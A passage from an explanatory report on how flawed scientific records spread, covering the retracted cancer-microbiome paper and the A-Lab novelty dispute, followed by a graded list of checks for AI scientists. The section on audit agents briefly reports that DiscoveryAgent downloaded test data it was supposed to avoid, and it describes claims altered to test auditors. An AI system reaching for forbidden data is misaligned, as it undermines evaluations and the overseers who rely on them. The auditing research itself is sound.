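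Their clearest example is Hepandensovirus, which the original model treated as the most important sign of a rare cancer of the adrenal gland. Steven Salzberg, one of the critics, points out in Retraction Watch's *All authors agree to retraction of Nature article* (2024) that this virus infects shrimp. None of the adrenal tumors contained a single read from it. But normalization gave 71 of the 79 tumors exactly the same value, about 3.0789, and only 77 of all the other samples had a value that low. A model could therefore use this value to identify most of the adrenal tumors.

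The team then tested whether this could happen on a larger scale. They selected 12,803 tumor samples and 66 groups of microbes for which every raw count was zero, so a model could learn nothing from the data. But when they replaced the zeros with the original study's normalized values and ran that study's code, the resulting models recognized, in the median case, 94% of the tumors of a given type and correctly ruled out 90% of the others. For 14 of the 32 cancers, they were at least as accurate as the original models.

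Gihawi and colleagues could not determine exactly where the normalization went wrong, but they suspect that information about cancer type leaked into the adjusted values. This can happen even if nobody gives the software the diagnosis, for example when most samples of one cancer come from the same sequencing center.

### The defense and the retraction

Knight's team rejected both criticisms. In *Robustness of cancer microbiome signals over a broad range of methodological variation*, Sepich-Poore, McDonald and colleagues (2024) reported that only 583 of the 59,963 genomes in their main database, about 1%, contained human DNA. They removed every group of microbes with even one affected genome, and their models performed about as well as before.

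But the share of contaminated genomes is a poor guide to the number of false matches, because millions of human reads can match the same few fragments. The filter, which relied on Conterminator, may also have missed some contamination. A more sensitive tool that the team built found 229 contaminated genomes, instead of 114, in a second database from the original study.

The team also argued that the critics had found fewer microbes because the critics used a more complete human genome, which did not exist in 2020. They showed that filtering with a newer human reference reduced the microbial counts about 25-fold on average. The newer genome's absence in 2020 is a fair defense against the charge that the team ignored an available tool, but the drop in counts supports the critics' main point that many of the supposed microbial reads were human.

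The team noted that they had never given the normalization software the cancer type. When they analyzed each sequencing center separately, models trained on raw counts did about as well as models trained on normalized counts and relied on similar microbes, so the signal in those tests did not depend on normalization alone. But the raw counts included the false matches, and the comparison does not explain how data full of zeros could identify cancers.

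Finally, the team applied the critics' method to all the available samples and still found differences between cancers. These differences could come from microbes in the tumors or from laboratory contamination, which matters most when a sample contains very little microbial DNA. Gihawi, Cooper and Brewer (2023), in *Caution regarding the specificities of pan-cancer microbial structure*, had already recommended using data with weaker batch effects and models that distinguish all the cancers at once, instead of one cancer from all the rest.

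*Nature* had experts review both sides and retracted the paper on June 26, 2024. The notice, which Retraction Watch reproduces, states that the review confirmed problems with some of the findings and that the evidence no longer supported the conclusions based on them. All the authors agreed to the retraction, but *Cancer blood test concepts may be based on flawed science*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that Knight still considered the major conclusions true.

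Later work has mostly favored the critics. *Comprehensive analysis of microbial content in whole-genome sequencing samples* covered 5,734 samples from 25 types of cancer and found the original counts were often more than 1,000 times too high. Salzberg says in ecancer's *In extensive sequencing study scientists find few links between cancer and microbiome* that the team found no association between microbes and many types of cancer. He worked on both the critique and the later study, so the two are not fully independent.

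The retraction does not rule out microbes in tumors. Salzberg told MDedge, "I can't prove there's no cancer microbiome". *The new microbiome on the block* notes that decades of experiments support the presence of microbes in at least a few tumor types. *Rethinking the tumor microbiome*, a review written after the retraction, also accepts that tumors can host microbes but emphasizes how hard it is to separate their faint signal from human DNA.

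More than a dozen other studies had used the faulty counts. Hermida, Gertz and Ruppin repeated the analysis from one of them, their 2022 study on predicting survival and drug response, with an updated method. They could not reproduce their results and retracted the paper (*Retraction Note*). Another journal issued an *Expression of Concern* (2024) about a study of adrenal cancer while its authors reanalyzed their data.

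### Ordered and disordered crystals

The dispute over the A-Lab concerns how atoms are arranged in a crystal. Table salt consists of sodium and chlorine atoms in a regular grid. If potassium replaces some of the sodium, the grid stays the same, but the two metals can fill the sodium positions in two ways. In an ordered crystal, sodium and potassium occupy separate sets of positions in a repeating pattern, while in a disordered crystal they share the same positions at random.

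Crystallographers describe this mixture with fractional occupancies, such as three-quarters sodium and one-quarter potassium at each position. They describe the disordered parts of metal-organic frameworks the same way.

The quantum-mechanical calculations behind the Materials Project need a whole atom of a specific element at every position, so the database lists ordered structures even for materials that are disordered in reality. The calculations used to judge stability also describe the material at absolute zero, whereas heat tends to favor random mixing. A furnace may therefore produce a disordered version of the ordered crystal in the database.

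This also makes it hard to tell whether a material is new. Suppose chemists made a disordered crystal decades ago, and a computed database now lists an ordered crystal with the same elements in the same proportions. A program that compares structures may correctly treat the ordered version as unknown. A laboratory that then tries to make it must show that the atoms in its sample are ordered, because it may have only remade the disordered crystal.

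### The A-Lab's 41 compounds

*An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials* (Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues, 2023) describes the A-Lab, a robotic laboratory in Berkeley, California, that makes inorganic powders. Machine-learning models trained on published papers propose recipes. Robots mix the ingredients, heat them and measure the product with X-rays. Other models identify the product from its X-ray pattern. If less than half of the product is the target material, the system plans another attempt.

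The team chose its targets from Materials Project entries marked "theoretical", meaning they were not in the main database of experimental inorganic crystals. They removed compositions that appeared in a handbook or in a collection of recipes from more than 24,000 papers, as well as materials that would react with air. The A-Lab performed 353 experiments in 17 days, and the team originally reported 41 new compounds from 58 targets. Two more followed after people reground and reheated samples from failed attempts.

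Leeman, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis*, concluded that none of the 43 was new. They looked most closely at 36 that the A-Lab team had classified as full successes, and found at least one of four problems in 35 of them:

| Problem | Compounds, out of 36 |
|---|---|
| No evidence for the predicted order, and a known disordered version exists | 24 |
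| The proposed structure fits the X-ray data very poorly | 18 |
| The team tested a different structure from the one it had predicted | 8 |
| Chemists had already reported the compound | 3 |

The 24 compounds in the first row are the basis for the critics' estimate that two-thirds of the successes were probably known materials.

One of them, Mg₃NiO₄, shows how they reached this conclusion. The Materials Project predicted a crystal in which magnesium and nickel have separate positions. Magnesium oxide and nickel oxide can also mix at random in any proportion, and the size of the repeating unit then changes roughly in line with the proportion of nickel. The unit is 4.2140 angstroms wide in pure magnesium oxide and 4.1718 in pure nickel oxide. (An angstrom is a ten-billionth of a meter.) The A-Lab's sample measured 4.2031, so the share of nickel among its metal atoms was about:

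(4.2140 − 4.2031) / (4.2140 − 4.1718) ≈ 26%

This is close to the 25% in the formula Mg₃NiO₄, so the lab had probably combined the ingredients in the right proportions. But an ordered crystal would produce extra peaks in the X-ray pattern, including one at about 21 degrees, and the measured pattern lacked them. The sample was therefore most likely an ordinary mixed oxide of a kind chemists have studied for years.

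X-rays cannot always distinguish an ordered compound from a disordered version of it. Five of the compounds contained lead, antimony and a third metal, such as tin, that replaces some of the antimony. Tin and antimony have nearly the same number of electrons and scatter X-rays almost equally, so the ordered and disordered versions produce nearly identical patterns. Chemists had reported disordered versions of all five compounds in the 1980s. Leeman and colleagues argue that researchers should not claim a new material when a known one explains the data equally well.

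The critics did not have the raw measurements, so they reconstructed the X-ray data from published graphs, and they acknowledged that others could improve on their fits. They also praised the automation itself, including the software's ability to propose reasonable recipes.

### The A-Lab correction

In the A-Lab team's 2026 correction to the paper, *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that they intended "new" to mean new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They reanalyzed the X-ray patterns by hand and confirmed 36 of the 40 reported successes, while the other four were inconclusive. They also dropped one compound that had been in the training data by mistake. The corrected result is 36 compounds from 57 targets.

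In the correction, the A-Lab team largely concedes the point about novelty, acknowledging earlier reports of the same or closely related compositions for many of the targets. But the two sides still use different standards for success. Leeman and colleagues wanted proof of the predicted order, while the A-Lab team counts a disordered version as a success if it has the same overall composition and crystal structure. By that standard, the A-Lab can have made its target even if the material was already known. The 36 confirmed compounds are also not the same set as the 36 the critics examined, which included two made with human help.

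Running experiments did expose some errors in the computed data. The Materials Project had predicted that the compound YbMoO₄ was stable, but the A-Lab could not make it. The team traced the prediction to poorly chosen settings that made a competing compound, ytterbium oxide, look less stable than it is. Every attempt to make La₅Mn₅O₁₆ instead produced LaMnO₃, a well-known material that the calculations had wrongly rated as highly unstable. These errors were easy to notice because the experiments failed, whereas the mistakes about novelty came from experiments that seemed to succeed.

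### How the errors came to light

Different kinds of knowledge exposed the three problems, and the critiques took very different amounts of time:

| | Enzyme functions | Cancer microbes | A-Lab |
|---|---|---|---|
| What exposed the problem | A specialist's knowledge of one protein | Microbes that do not live in people | X-ray patterns that known materials could explain |
| How critics confirmed it | Manual check of 453 predictions | New analysis of the original sequence data | New fits to the published X-ray patterns |
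| Earlier warning | Experiments from 2009 | Contamination audit from 2019 | Papers from the 1980s |
| Time from publication to the main journal critique | 20 months | 3 years and 7 months | 3 months |

In each case, evidence that could have raised doubts was public before the disputed paper appeared, but it was hard to connect to the right record. A search for YciO's closest match returned the misleading label, not the experiments that contradicted it. The A-Lab's search for known compounds missed disordered materials that were in the experimental database. The two sources could also write the same composition differently, such as Sn₂Sb₂Pb₄O₁₃ and Pb₂SnSbO₆.₅. The second formula is the first divided by two, but a program that compared them as text would treat them as different compounds.

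The projects' own tests did not catch the main errors. The enzyme network's test data came from the same database as its training data, and the cancer models' test data had gone through the same faulty processing. The laboratory test of YciO showed that the protein could carry out a reaction, but not that this was its function in the cell. The A-Lab's software checked whether the target material could explain an X-ray pattern, but the critics also asked whether a known material could explain it just as well.

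The A-Lab critique may have appeared quickly partly because A-Lab's results were easy to check. A chemist could compare the published patterns with known materials, whereas Gihawi and colleagues had to download and reprocess more than a thousand samples, and de Crécy-Lagard and colleagues needed detailed knowledge of hundreds of unrelated proteins. Thomas points out that such work earns little recognition. The enzyme paper had about 22,000 views and ranked in the top 5% of research for online attention, while the preprint that criticized it received a fraction of that attention.

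Corrections then took time to reach other records. *Correction* (Pentimalli, Krstic-Demonacos and colleagues, 2025) amended a paper on mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs, because it cited the retracted microbe study. It appeared in October 2025, nearly 16 months after the retraction. On PubMed Central, a free archive of biomedical papers, the A-Lab article's abstract has the corrected figures of 36 compounds and 57 targets, but the summary line below it still lists the lab's discoveries as "41 novel compounds from a set of 58 targets".

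## Checks an AI scientist should make before trusting a source

Corrections reach other records slowly, so an AI scientist cannot assume that a record it retrieves is up to date or correct. Before trusting a record, it can run the checks below. Those that take less effort mostly come first, so that it can reject many bad records early.

| Check | Fault it catches | Cost | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
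| 1. Confirm the identifier, release and number of records | Wrong, outdated or missing records | A few queries | Misses a wrong label in the right record |
| 2. Trace the claim to its first experiment | Labels without direct support | Minutes or more per claim | The trail often breaks |
| 3. Look up retractions and corrections | Withdrawn findings | A few lookups per paper | Misses bad papers that are still in good standing |
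| 4. Count independent sources | Copies that look like confirmation | Tracing each source | Databases often omit where a record came from |
| 5. Test plausibility | Impossible or unlikely values | Very little, once someone has written the rules | Misses plausible errors |
| 6. Screen for contamination | DNA from another organism | Computing time | Misses species that the reference set lacks |
| 7. Search for earlier reports | Known results that look new | Searches under several names | Cannot prove that nobody got there first |
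| 8. Look for null results and missing groups | One-sided evidence | Extra searches | Many failures remain unpublished |
| 9. Repeat the analysis without the record | Conclusions that depend on one doubtful value | One more run | Does not show whether the record is wrong |
| 10. Log every query and decision | Mistakes by the agent itself | Storage and some time | Shows what happened, not whether it was right |
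| 11. Ask a person or run an experiment | Errors that no record reveals | Hours to months | People and experiments can also mislead |

The log appears near the end because people mostly read it last, but an agent has to start it with the first query.

### The right record, complete and current

An identifier can point to the wrong thing. CAS, which sells curated chemistry data, cites a 2023 study that compared more than 8,500 organic substances across three databases and found 736 inconsistent entries and 48 more cases where the substance's identity was unclear. An agent should therefore open the record behind each identifier and compare its name, organism or structure with what it expected.

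The same comparison exposes references to papers that don't exist, which language models sometimes invent. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* describes an automated audit of 126 million references in 2.5 million papers. The system looked up each stated identifier in PubMed and Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications, and compared the record with the reference. It then searched four databases for the suspicious references that remained after filtering. According to Fortune (2026), one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 had at least one nonexistent reference, up from one in 2,828 in 2023.

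The agent should also save the database's release number and compare the number of records it received with the total the database reports. A shortfall may mean that the download stopped after one batch. Fixed retrieval tools such as gget virus prevent many of these mistakes.

An agent can retrieve a correct value and then introduce an error into it. *Building verifiable databases at scale from the chemical literature* (2025) traced the errors of two general-purpose agents that extracted chemical reactions from graphics. The agents had written or edited 71% to 80% of the wrong structures themselves instead of copying them from a tool's output, depending on the agent and the type of molecule. A script that passes values directly from the query to the analysis avoids this mistake.

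### From the evidence code to the first experiment

An evidence code does not prove a claim, so the agent still has to find the evidence for it. If one of UniProt's rules assigned a label, the agent can trace it to the original papers, as with MiaB. It should then be able to state which protein the researchers tested, from which species, and under what conditions. If it can trace the claim only to another database or a review article, the claim may still be true, but the agent should record that it found no experiment.

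The agent also has to read each paper it cites, because a citation may not support the statement attached to it. *sciwrite-lint* (Samsonau, 2026) cites a review of 15 studies that put the rate of quotation errors at 14.5%, most of them serious. Samsonau's software automates part of the check. It downloads the cited papers, finds the passages closest to each claim, and uses a language model to judge whether they support it. Checking a typical paper with 50 references takes about 800 model calls and up to 30 minutes on a consumer graphics card.

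The software caught 98.5% of the errors that Samsonau planted in test papers. It reads the cited papers but not the papers they cite, so it could miss a claim whose original experiment is three citations away.

Looking up a claim in a curated database is faster than tracing it but is a weaker test. GeneAgent, a system from the US National Institutes of Health, describes what a set of genes has in common. It splits its draft into separate claims, looks them up in curated databases, and revises the draft. Experts who reviewed 132 claims agreed with 92% of its verification decisions. Checking claims this way can catch functions that a language model invented, but not errors in the databases themselves. For example, if GeneAgent checked UniProt for the claim that YcaO helps modify the protein S12, it would count the disputed label as support.

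### How to query retraction data

To check the papers behind a claim, an agent can proceed as follows:

1. Collect the DOI (the permanent identifier) of each paper. A preprint and its published version usually have different DOIs, so the agent needs both.
2. Request each DOI's record from Crossref and look for later updates. These include retractions, corrections and expressions of concern, each with a link to the notice.
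3. Look up the same DOI in the Retraction Watch data, which Crossref distributes free of charge. The entries give the date and the reasons.
4. Read the notice and decide whether the problem affects the claim. Fabricated data usually does, while a dispute over authorship may not.
5. Repeat the search just before using or publishing the result.

The agent needs to check both Crossref and the Retraction Watch data, because publishers don't always register their notices with Crossref, and the people who maintain the Retraction Watch data can miss some. If a paper has no DOI, the agent has to match the title, authors and year, which is less reliable. When it finds nothing, it should log "no retraction found on this date" rather than "valid". Lookups take very little time or compute with a local copy of the data, such as the one in Samsonau's software, which has about 60,000 entries.

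Chauhan proposes scoring AI scientists on how they handle retracted work:

score = 1 − (retracted papers cited as support without a warning) / (all citations that support a claim)

If a system supports its claims with 20 papers and one is retracted but not marked as retracted, it scores 0.95. Chauhan notes that a system that cites broadly may often score about 0.998 without checking anything, because retractions are rare. The score is therefore more informative on disputed topics, where retracted papers are concentrated.

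The formula also gives a perfect score to a system that cites nothing, because the rules set the denominator to 1 in that case. The penalty for citing a retracted paper is the same whether the whole conclusion depends on it or only a minor remark. A better benchmark would also count how many conclusions would change without the retracted papers.

### Copies and independent sources

An agent should group its sources by origin before it counts them, since three copies of one annotation are only one piece of evidence. Records belong together if they come from the same experiment or dataset, or if one database imported them from another. Two papers from the same laboratory may be partly independent, for example if their experiments used different methods but the same cell line.

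A language model's memory is not a separate source. *Molecular Déjà Vu* (2026) examines how leading models retrieve molecular properties such as boiling points digit for digit. If an agent checks a database's boiling point against a value retrieved this way and the two match, the model may only be repeating the database entry.

Disagreement between sources can be more useful than agreement. *When Literature Data Mislead Artificial Intelligence in Materials Discovery* (Cheng, 2026) compares databases of solid electrolytes, which are battery materials, and gives an example in which ambiguous reporting led to a hundredfold error in conductivity. Comparing sources can reveal such a conflict, but the agent then has to check the original paper to settle it.

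### Plausibility and contamination

Software can catch some errors by applying known rules, such as the limits on a metal's oxidation state in a crystal. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* reports a test of such rules on data that a language model had extracted from papers about electro-optic crystals, which bend light differently under a voltage. The first set of checks stopped 402 of 816 values. The researchers then compared 112 accepted values with a hand-checked reference and found 30 defective. Additional simple rules caught 21 of the 30, mostly by using the fact that a crystal's symmetry forces certain values to be zero.

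The remaining nine errors show the limit of this approach. In an earlier run, nearly half of the false results were correct numbers with the wrong label or conditions, which can look plausible. The analytica-world article *AI-Powered Data Analysis Uncovers Issues in Scientific Publications* describes a related problem in 3,000 files that accompanied chemistry papers. An AI-powered tool found systematic errors in the reported molecular masses, including miscalculated values that appeared valid.

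Biology has fewer strict rules, but an agent can still check whether the organism has the rest of the pathway, whether the protein has the amino acids that the reaction requires, and whether the cell makes the starting material. These checks would have cast doubt on the mycothiol enzyme that a neural network predicted in *E. coli*. A surprising answer is a reason to investigate the record rather than delete it, because a real discovery can also look implausible.

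For a DNA or protein record, the agent should also check whether NCBI has marked the genome as contaminated, and if not, run a screen such as FCS-GX. It can look at the neighboring genes too, since a gene on a long fragment surrounded by typical genes of the species is less suspicious than one alone on a short fragment. For experiments on cells, the agent should look up the cell line in the register of misidentified lines.

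### Earlier reports, failures and missing groups

Before an AI scientist presents a result as new, it should search for the same thing under other names. For a material, it should reduce formulas to a standard form and include disordered versions of the crystal. For a protein, it should search for close relatives and old gene names. It should also check whether something already known could explain the data equally well, as critics did with the A-Lab's X-ray patterns. If it still finds nothing, it can report which databases it searched and when.

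An agent needs different search terms to find failures than to find successes. Chauhan cites evidence that authors tend to leave negative findings out of their abstracts, so a search of titles and abstracts can miss them. The agent should search full texts for failed replications and compare trial registries with the published trials. It should also list the groups the evidence covers, such as the ancestry of patients and controls in a genetic study, because an average may not show that a group is missing.

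An AI scientist cannot find unreported experiments by searching the literature. *Agentic Discovery of Cryomicroneedle Formulations* (2026) describes a model trained on published recipes to predict how many cells survive freezing in tiny needles of ice. The model explained about 25% of the variation in held-out literature data, but did worse in the first laboratory test. The researchers attributed this mainly to inconsistent data and reporting bias. The model had given most weight to ingredients that were common or successful in the literature. The team then retrained it on the laboratory results, including the poor ones.

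### Analyses without the doubtful record

An agent can find out how much a doubtful record matters by removing it and rerunning the analysis. It should remove every record with the same origin, since any copies left in the data could hide the record's effect.

Researchers rate thermoelectric materials, which turn heat into electricity, by zT, a property called Z multiplied by the absolute temperature. In *Autonomous Analysis of Thermoelectric Materials Big Data by Multi-Agentic AI* (2026), six of 12 AI analyses had mistaken some values of Z for zT. At room temperature, about 300 kelvin, this mistake makes a value about 300 times too small. The affected values came from 125 papers and made up 0.3% to 2.3% of the data in those analyses.

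Retraining the models without these values changed R² on the test data (a measure of fit, where 1 is perfect) by less than 0.03 in either direction. The error therefore had little effect on overall accuracy. It could still have mattered in a search for the best material, because a good candidate with a value 300 times too small would have ranked near the bottom.

### Logs and audit agents

A useful log links each number in a report to the query, file and code that produced it. *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes an experiment in which agents kept a ledger linking 1.92 million reported numbers to their output files.

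*DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) measured how much such records help. DiscoveryAgent is an AI system that saves the code, data and reasoning at every step of a project. Separate "audit agents" can search these records, rerun analyses and answer a scientist's questions. The team took 50 claims from one of the system's projects, changed 25 to make the results look better, and asked an audit agent to find the false ones.

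The audit agents were scored with F1, which combines the share of false claims an agent found with the share of the claims it flagged that were actually false. A perfect score is 1. The best agent scored 0.965 with the full records but 0.268 with only the report. Half of the 50 claims were false, so flagging every claim would have scored 0.67. To score as low as 0.268, the agent must have missed most of the false claims.

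In an experiment with eight people, the four who had an audit agent found an average of 3.5 planted errors in an hour, compared with 0.25 for the four who had only the paper and code. Audit agents also found that DiscoveryAgent had downloaded test data it was supposed to avoid, and the team restored an earlier version of the project. But as Queen and colleagues acknowledge, these tests measure whether a report matches its records, not whether it is scientifically correct. If DiscoveryAgent had copied a wrong label from UniProt, its report would still match its log.

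### A supposed lactate oxidase

Suppose an AI scientist needs an enzyme for a sensor that measures lactate. It finds an unreviewed UniProt record that labels a soil bacterium's protein EC 1.1.3.15. Rembeza and Engqvist found that at least 78% of the labels in this class of oxidases were wrong. The record is imaginary, but the success rates below come from their laboratory tests.

The agent saves the protein record's accession number and database release, and confirms that the sequence and species match its request. The evidence code shows that software assigned the protein's label. The agent traces the label to a similar protein in another bacterium, but software assigned that label too, and the agent finds no earlier source. It therefore changes its note from "oxidizes lactate" to "labeled as an oxidase, no experiment found".

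One old paper mentions the second protein. Neither Crossref nor Retraction Watch lists a retraction for it, but that is little evidence for the protein's function, because the paper never tested the protein. Two other databases give the same function, but both imported it from UniProt, so the agent still has only one source and no experimental evidence.

The plausibility check is far more informative. If the protein lacks the domain that the characterized enzymes in this class share, the agent should drop the protein. Suppose it has the domain, and its gene sits on a long DNA fragment among typical genes of the bacterium, which makes contamination unlikely.

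A search for negative results then turns up the experiment by Rembeza and Engqvist, in which 10 of 24 proteins with the right domain showed no activity. The chance that this one works is therefore about 14 in 24, or 58%. For a protein picked at random from the class, it would be only about 13%, because just 22% of the sequences have the domain. If the laboratory can afford to test three candidates and their results are independent, the chance that at least one works is:

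Random candidates: 1 − (1 − 0.13)³ ≈ 34%

Candidates with the domain: 1 − (1 − 0.58)³ ≈ 93%

These figures are rough because some of the inactive proteins may have misfolded, and an active one may work better on an acid other than lactate. Even so, a domain search takes almost no effort and makes the laboratory work much more likely to succeed.

The agent then reruns its selection without the protein. If equally good candidates with direct experimental support remain, it can use one of them. If not, the project depends on this record, and a laboratory should test the protein before anyone builds the sensor. The test should include several acids and a known lactate oxidase under the same conditions. Without that comparison, a trace of activity could be mistaken for the protein's main function, as happened with YciO.

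### How well AI audits find errors

AI can also check whole databases. *Evaluating and improving AI agents for sequencing protocol understanding* (Poon, Goneos and colleagues, 2026) reports an audit of a hand-curated collection that describes how laboratories prepare DNA and RNA for sequencing. An AI agent compared the records for more than 70 protocols with the original documents and proposed corrections, and a human expert judged every substantive one. Of the 69 confirmed faults in the audit summary, 54 were old curation errors.

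That figure describes the causes of the faults, not the error rate of the collection. It also leaves out proposals that the expert rejected, so it does not show how often the agent raised a false alarm. In a separate test, agents reconstructed only three to five of 20 final DNA structures exactly. Agents may be better at spotting faults in an existing record than at writing a correct one.

Jones, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Self Driving Datasets*, took a different approach. Their system, Starling, searches 22.5 million biomedical papers and builds a new dataset, with a supporting passage for each record. The team compared its results with four curated datasets of drug properties. They looked only at molecules for which Starling had at least three records, and people reviewed the cases in which most of those records disagreed with the dataset:

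| Dataset | Property | Wrong in the dataset | Wrong in Starling |
|---|---|---|---|
| B3DB | Entry into the brain | 19.7% | 1.8% |
| BBB_Martins | Entry into the brain | 16.5% | 1.7% |
| Bioavailability_Ma | Absorption when swallowed | 7.3% | 0% |
| LD50_Zhu | Lethal dose | 5.5% | 1.5% |

All the figures are minimums, because nobody reviewed the cases in which Starling and the dataset agreed. The comparison also favors Starling, which could draw on several records for each molecule. Two other AI models rejected 0.6% to 7.8% of Starling's individual records, depending on the task and the model. These checks test whether a record matches its paper, so an accurate record of a fabricated result would pass.

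Some disagreements have no single right answer. In the data on brain entry and lethal doses, a third of the molecules with more than five records had at least two outcomes, each in at least 20% of the records. Conditions such as the dosing route explained part of the variation.

AI can also repair records. *LitMOF* (Kim, Kim and Kim, 2025) reports that its agents corrected 9,277 invalid crystal structures, or 69% of the structures from one major source that the CoRE MOF database had labeled unsuitable for simulation. A repaired structure can be chemically valid and still differ from the real material, so the number of repairs does not measure accuracy.

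AI checkers are getting better at finding errors within papers. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Willner and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2026) tested them on policy research. The first reasoning models found about 30% of the errors. By February 2026 the best models found about five in six, and in July one found 99% in a test with single errors. Over the past year, the lowest cost of finding half the errors fell about 90-fold.

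A high detection rate does not prevent false alarms. *In defense of astrophysics* (Durrett, 2026) examines an audit in which Claude Opus 5.5 supposedly found 872 major errors in published papers. The audit screened about 50,000 papers for superficial problems, but the 872 errors came from 659 papers that it checked more closely. Paul Torrey, an astrophysicist, looked at a few of the alleged errors in papers he knew. One was a statement that simulations matched observations, and Torrey considered the statement perhaps generous but supported by evidence. Durrett concludes that many of the "errors" were the AI's own, but a handful of examples cannot establish the rate of false alarms. As with retraction warnings, false alarms could outnumber real errors even at a low rate if most records are sound.

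### Effort in proportion to the stakes

Exhaustive checking could cancel out the speed that makes AI scientists useful. Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *From Fluent to Verifiable*, argue that auditing is already the bottleneck, because an agent can write a report in minutes but a careful reader then has to work out which passage supports which claim. They propose measuring how much effort an audit takes and how accurately claims are linked to evidence.

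The objection is right about exhaustive checking. Tracing every record in a dataset of a million proteins would be pointless as well as slow. But lookups of identifiers, evidence codes and retractions cost very little, and software can run them on every record. For the more expensive checks, the expected benefit is:

benefit = *p* × *d* × *L* − (1 − *p*) × *f* × *W* − *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the record is wrong, *d* is the chance that the check detects the error, and *L* is the loss from relying on a wrong record. The second term covers false alarms, where *f* is the share of sound records that the check rejects and *W* is the loss from rejecting one. Finally, *c* measures the resources the check uses.

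Suppose a record has a 10% chance of being wrong, and a check catches 80% of wrong records but also rejects 5% of sound ones. If relying on a wrong record would waste $5,000 of laboratory work and losing a sound one would cost $500, the check is worth up to about $378. If both losses are only $10, it is worth up to 35 cents. An AI scientist should therefore trace the source of a protein's label if it plans to manufacture the protein, but it can usually skip this check for one of 10,000 proteins in a chart.

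Repeating the analysis with a record left out helps the agent estimate *L*. If the conclusion stays the same, the agent can often stop checking the record. If it changes, the agent should trace the record to its source, look for independent evidence and, if doubt remains, ask a specialist. The agent should get a person's approval before it runs an expensive experiment, gives medical advice or deposits data in a public database, even if every automatic check passes.

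An agent searching for exceptional candidates should check the top of its list first. *No Value Is Better Than a Wrong Value* found that errors accounted for 89% of the 20 largest values in its uncleaned test data. Checking those 20 values would have exposed most of the false leads.

This approach can miss small errors that add up even if no single record matters much, so an agent should also check a random sample. If it finds no errors in 100 records, the true error rate is probably below 3%. A sample of this size gives little information about rare groups, which need samples of their own.

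### What databases must supply

An agent can trace a record's history only if the database has kept it. Databases therefore need to archive old releases, keep removed records findable, and report the full number of matches for every query. Each annotation should link to its immediate source and, where one exists, to the original experiment. With those links, a database could mark every record that depends on a retracted paper, including copies of the original record. Databases also need to store the units and conditions of measurements in separate fields that software can read.

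Databases should also publish their measured error rates. *ORCHID* (2026), which describes a collection of thermodynamic data on materials, reports an AI-assisted audit that found wrong values in 3 of 110 sampled literature records. The paper also gives a likely range for the error rate, 0.9% to 7.7%, so users can see how uncertain the estimate is.

*VerifiedLab* (Yao, Dong and colleagues, 2026) makes AI agents act on reliability scores. An AI model extracted up to 97 facts about the best solar cell in each of 10,258 papers, and two AI judges checked them. VerifiedLab then scores the reliability of each category of facts, such as fabrication or stability. When a team of AI scientists uses the data, a gate admits only the categories that score above a set threshold, and a critic removes claims that depend on the others. In a demonstration, the critic removed part of a proposal because it depended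 on excluded data. The system also withheld claims about how long cells last, because stability data were the least reliable.

Because the scores apply to whole categories, the gate can pass a wrong number in a reliable category, and it blocks every number in an unreliable one, even those that are correct. The two judges' scores differed by less than one percentage point in every category, but one judge was the same model that had extracted the facts, so it may have repeated some of its own mistakes.

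Chauhan proposes a standard format for recording failed experiments, which would include the hypothesis, method, outcome, effect size and its uncertainty, source, and any preregistered plan. Chauhan also wants journals and conferences to require a "training corpus card" for each AI scientist. The card would list the system's sources, its share of negative results, how it handles retractions, and whether its own reports can be added to its search index.

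Finally, databases need a way to receive corrections from agents without overwhelming their curators. Tools for this work are already spreading. *Google Antigravity* (Mazumdar, Willmore and colleagues, December 2026) introduced one that curates datasets and another that checks citations. If many agents send reports like the 872 supposed astrophysics errors, curators could spend more time on false alarms than on real mistakes. A database could require each report to include the disputed record, the passage that contradicts it and a proposed correction, and leave the decision to a curator, as Poon and colleagues did.
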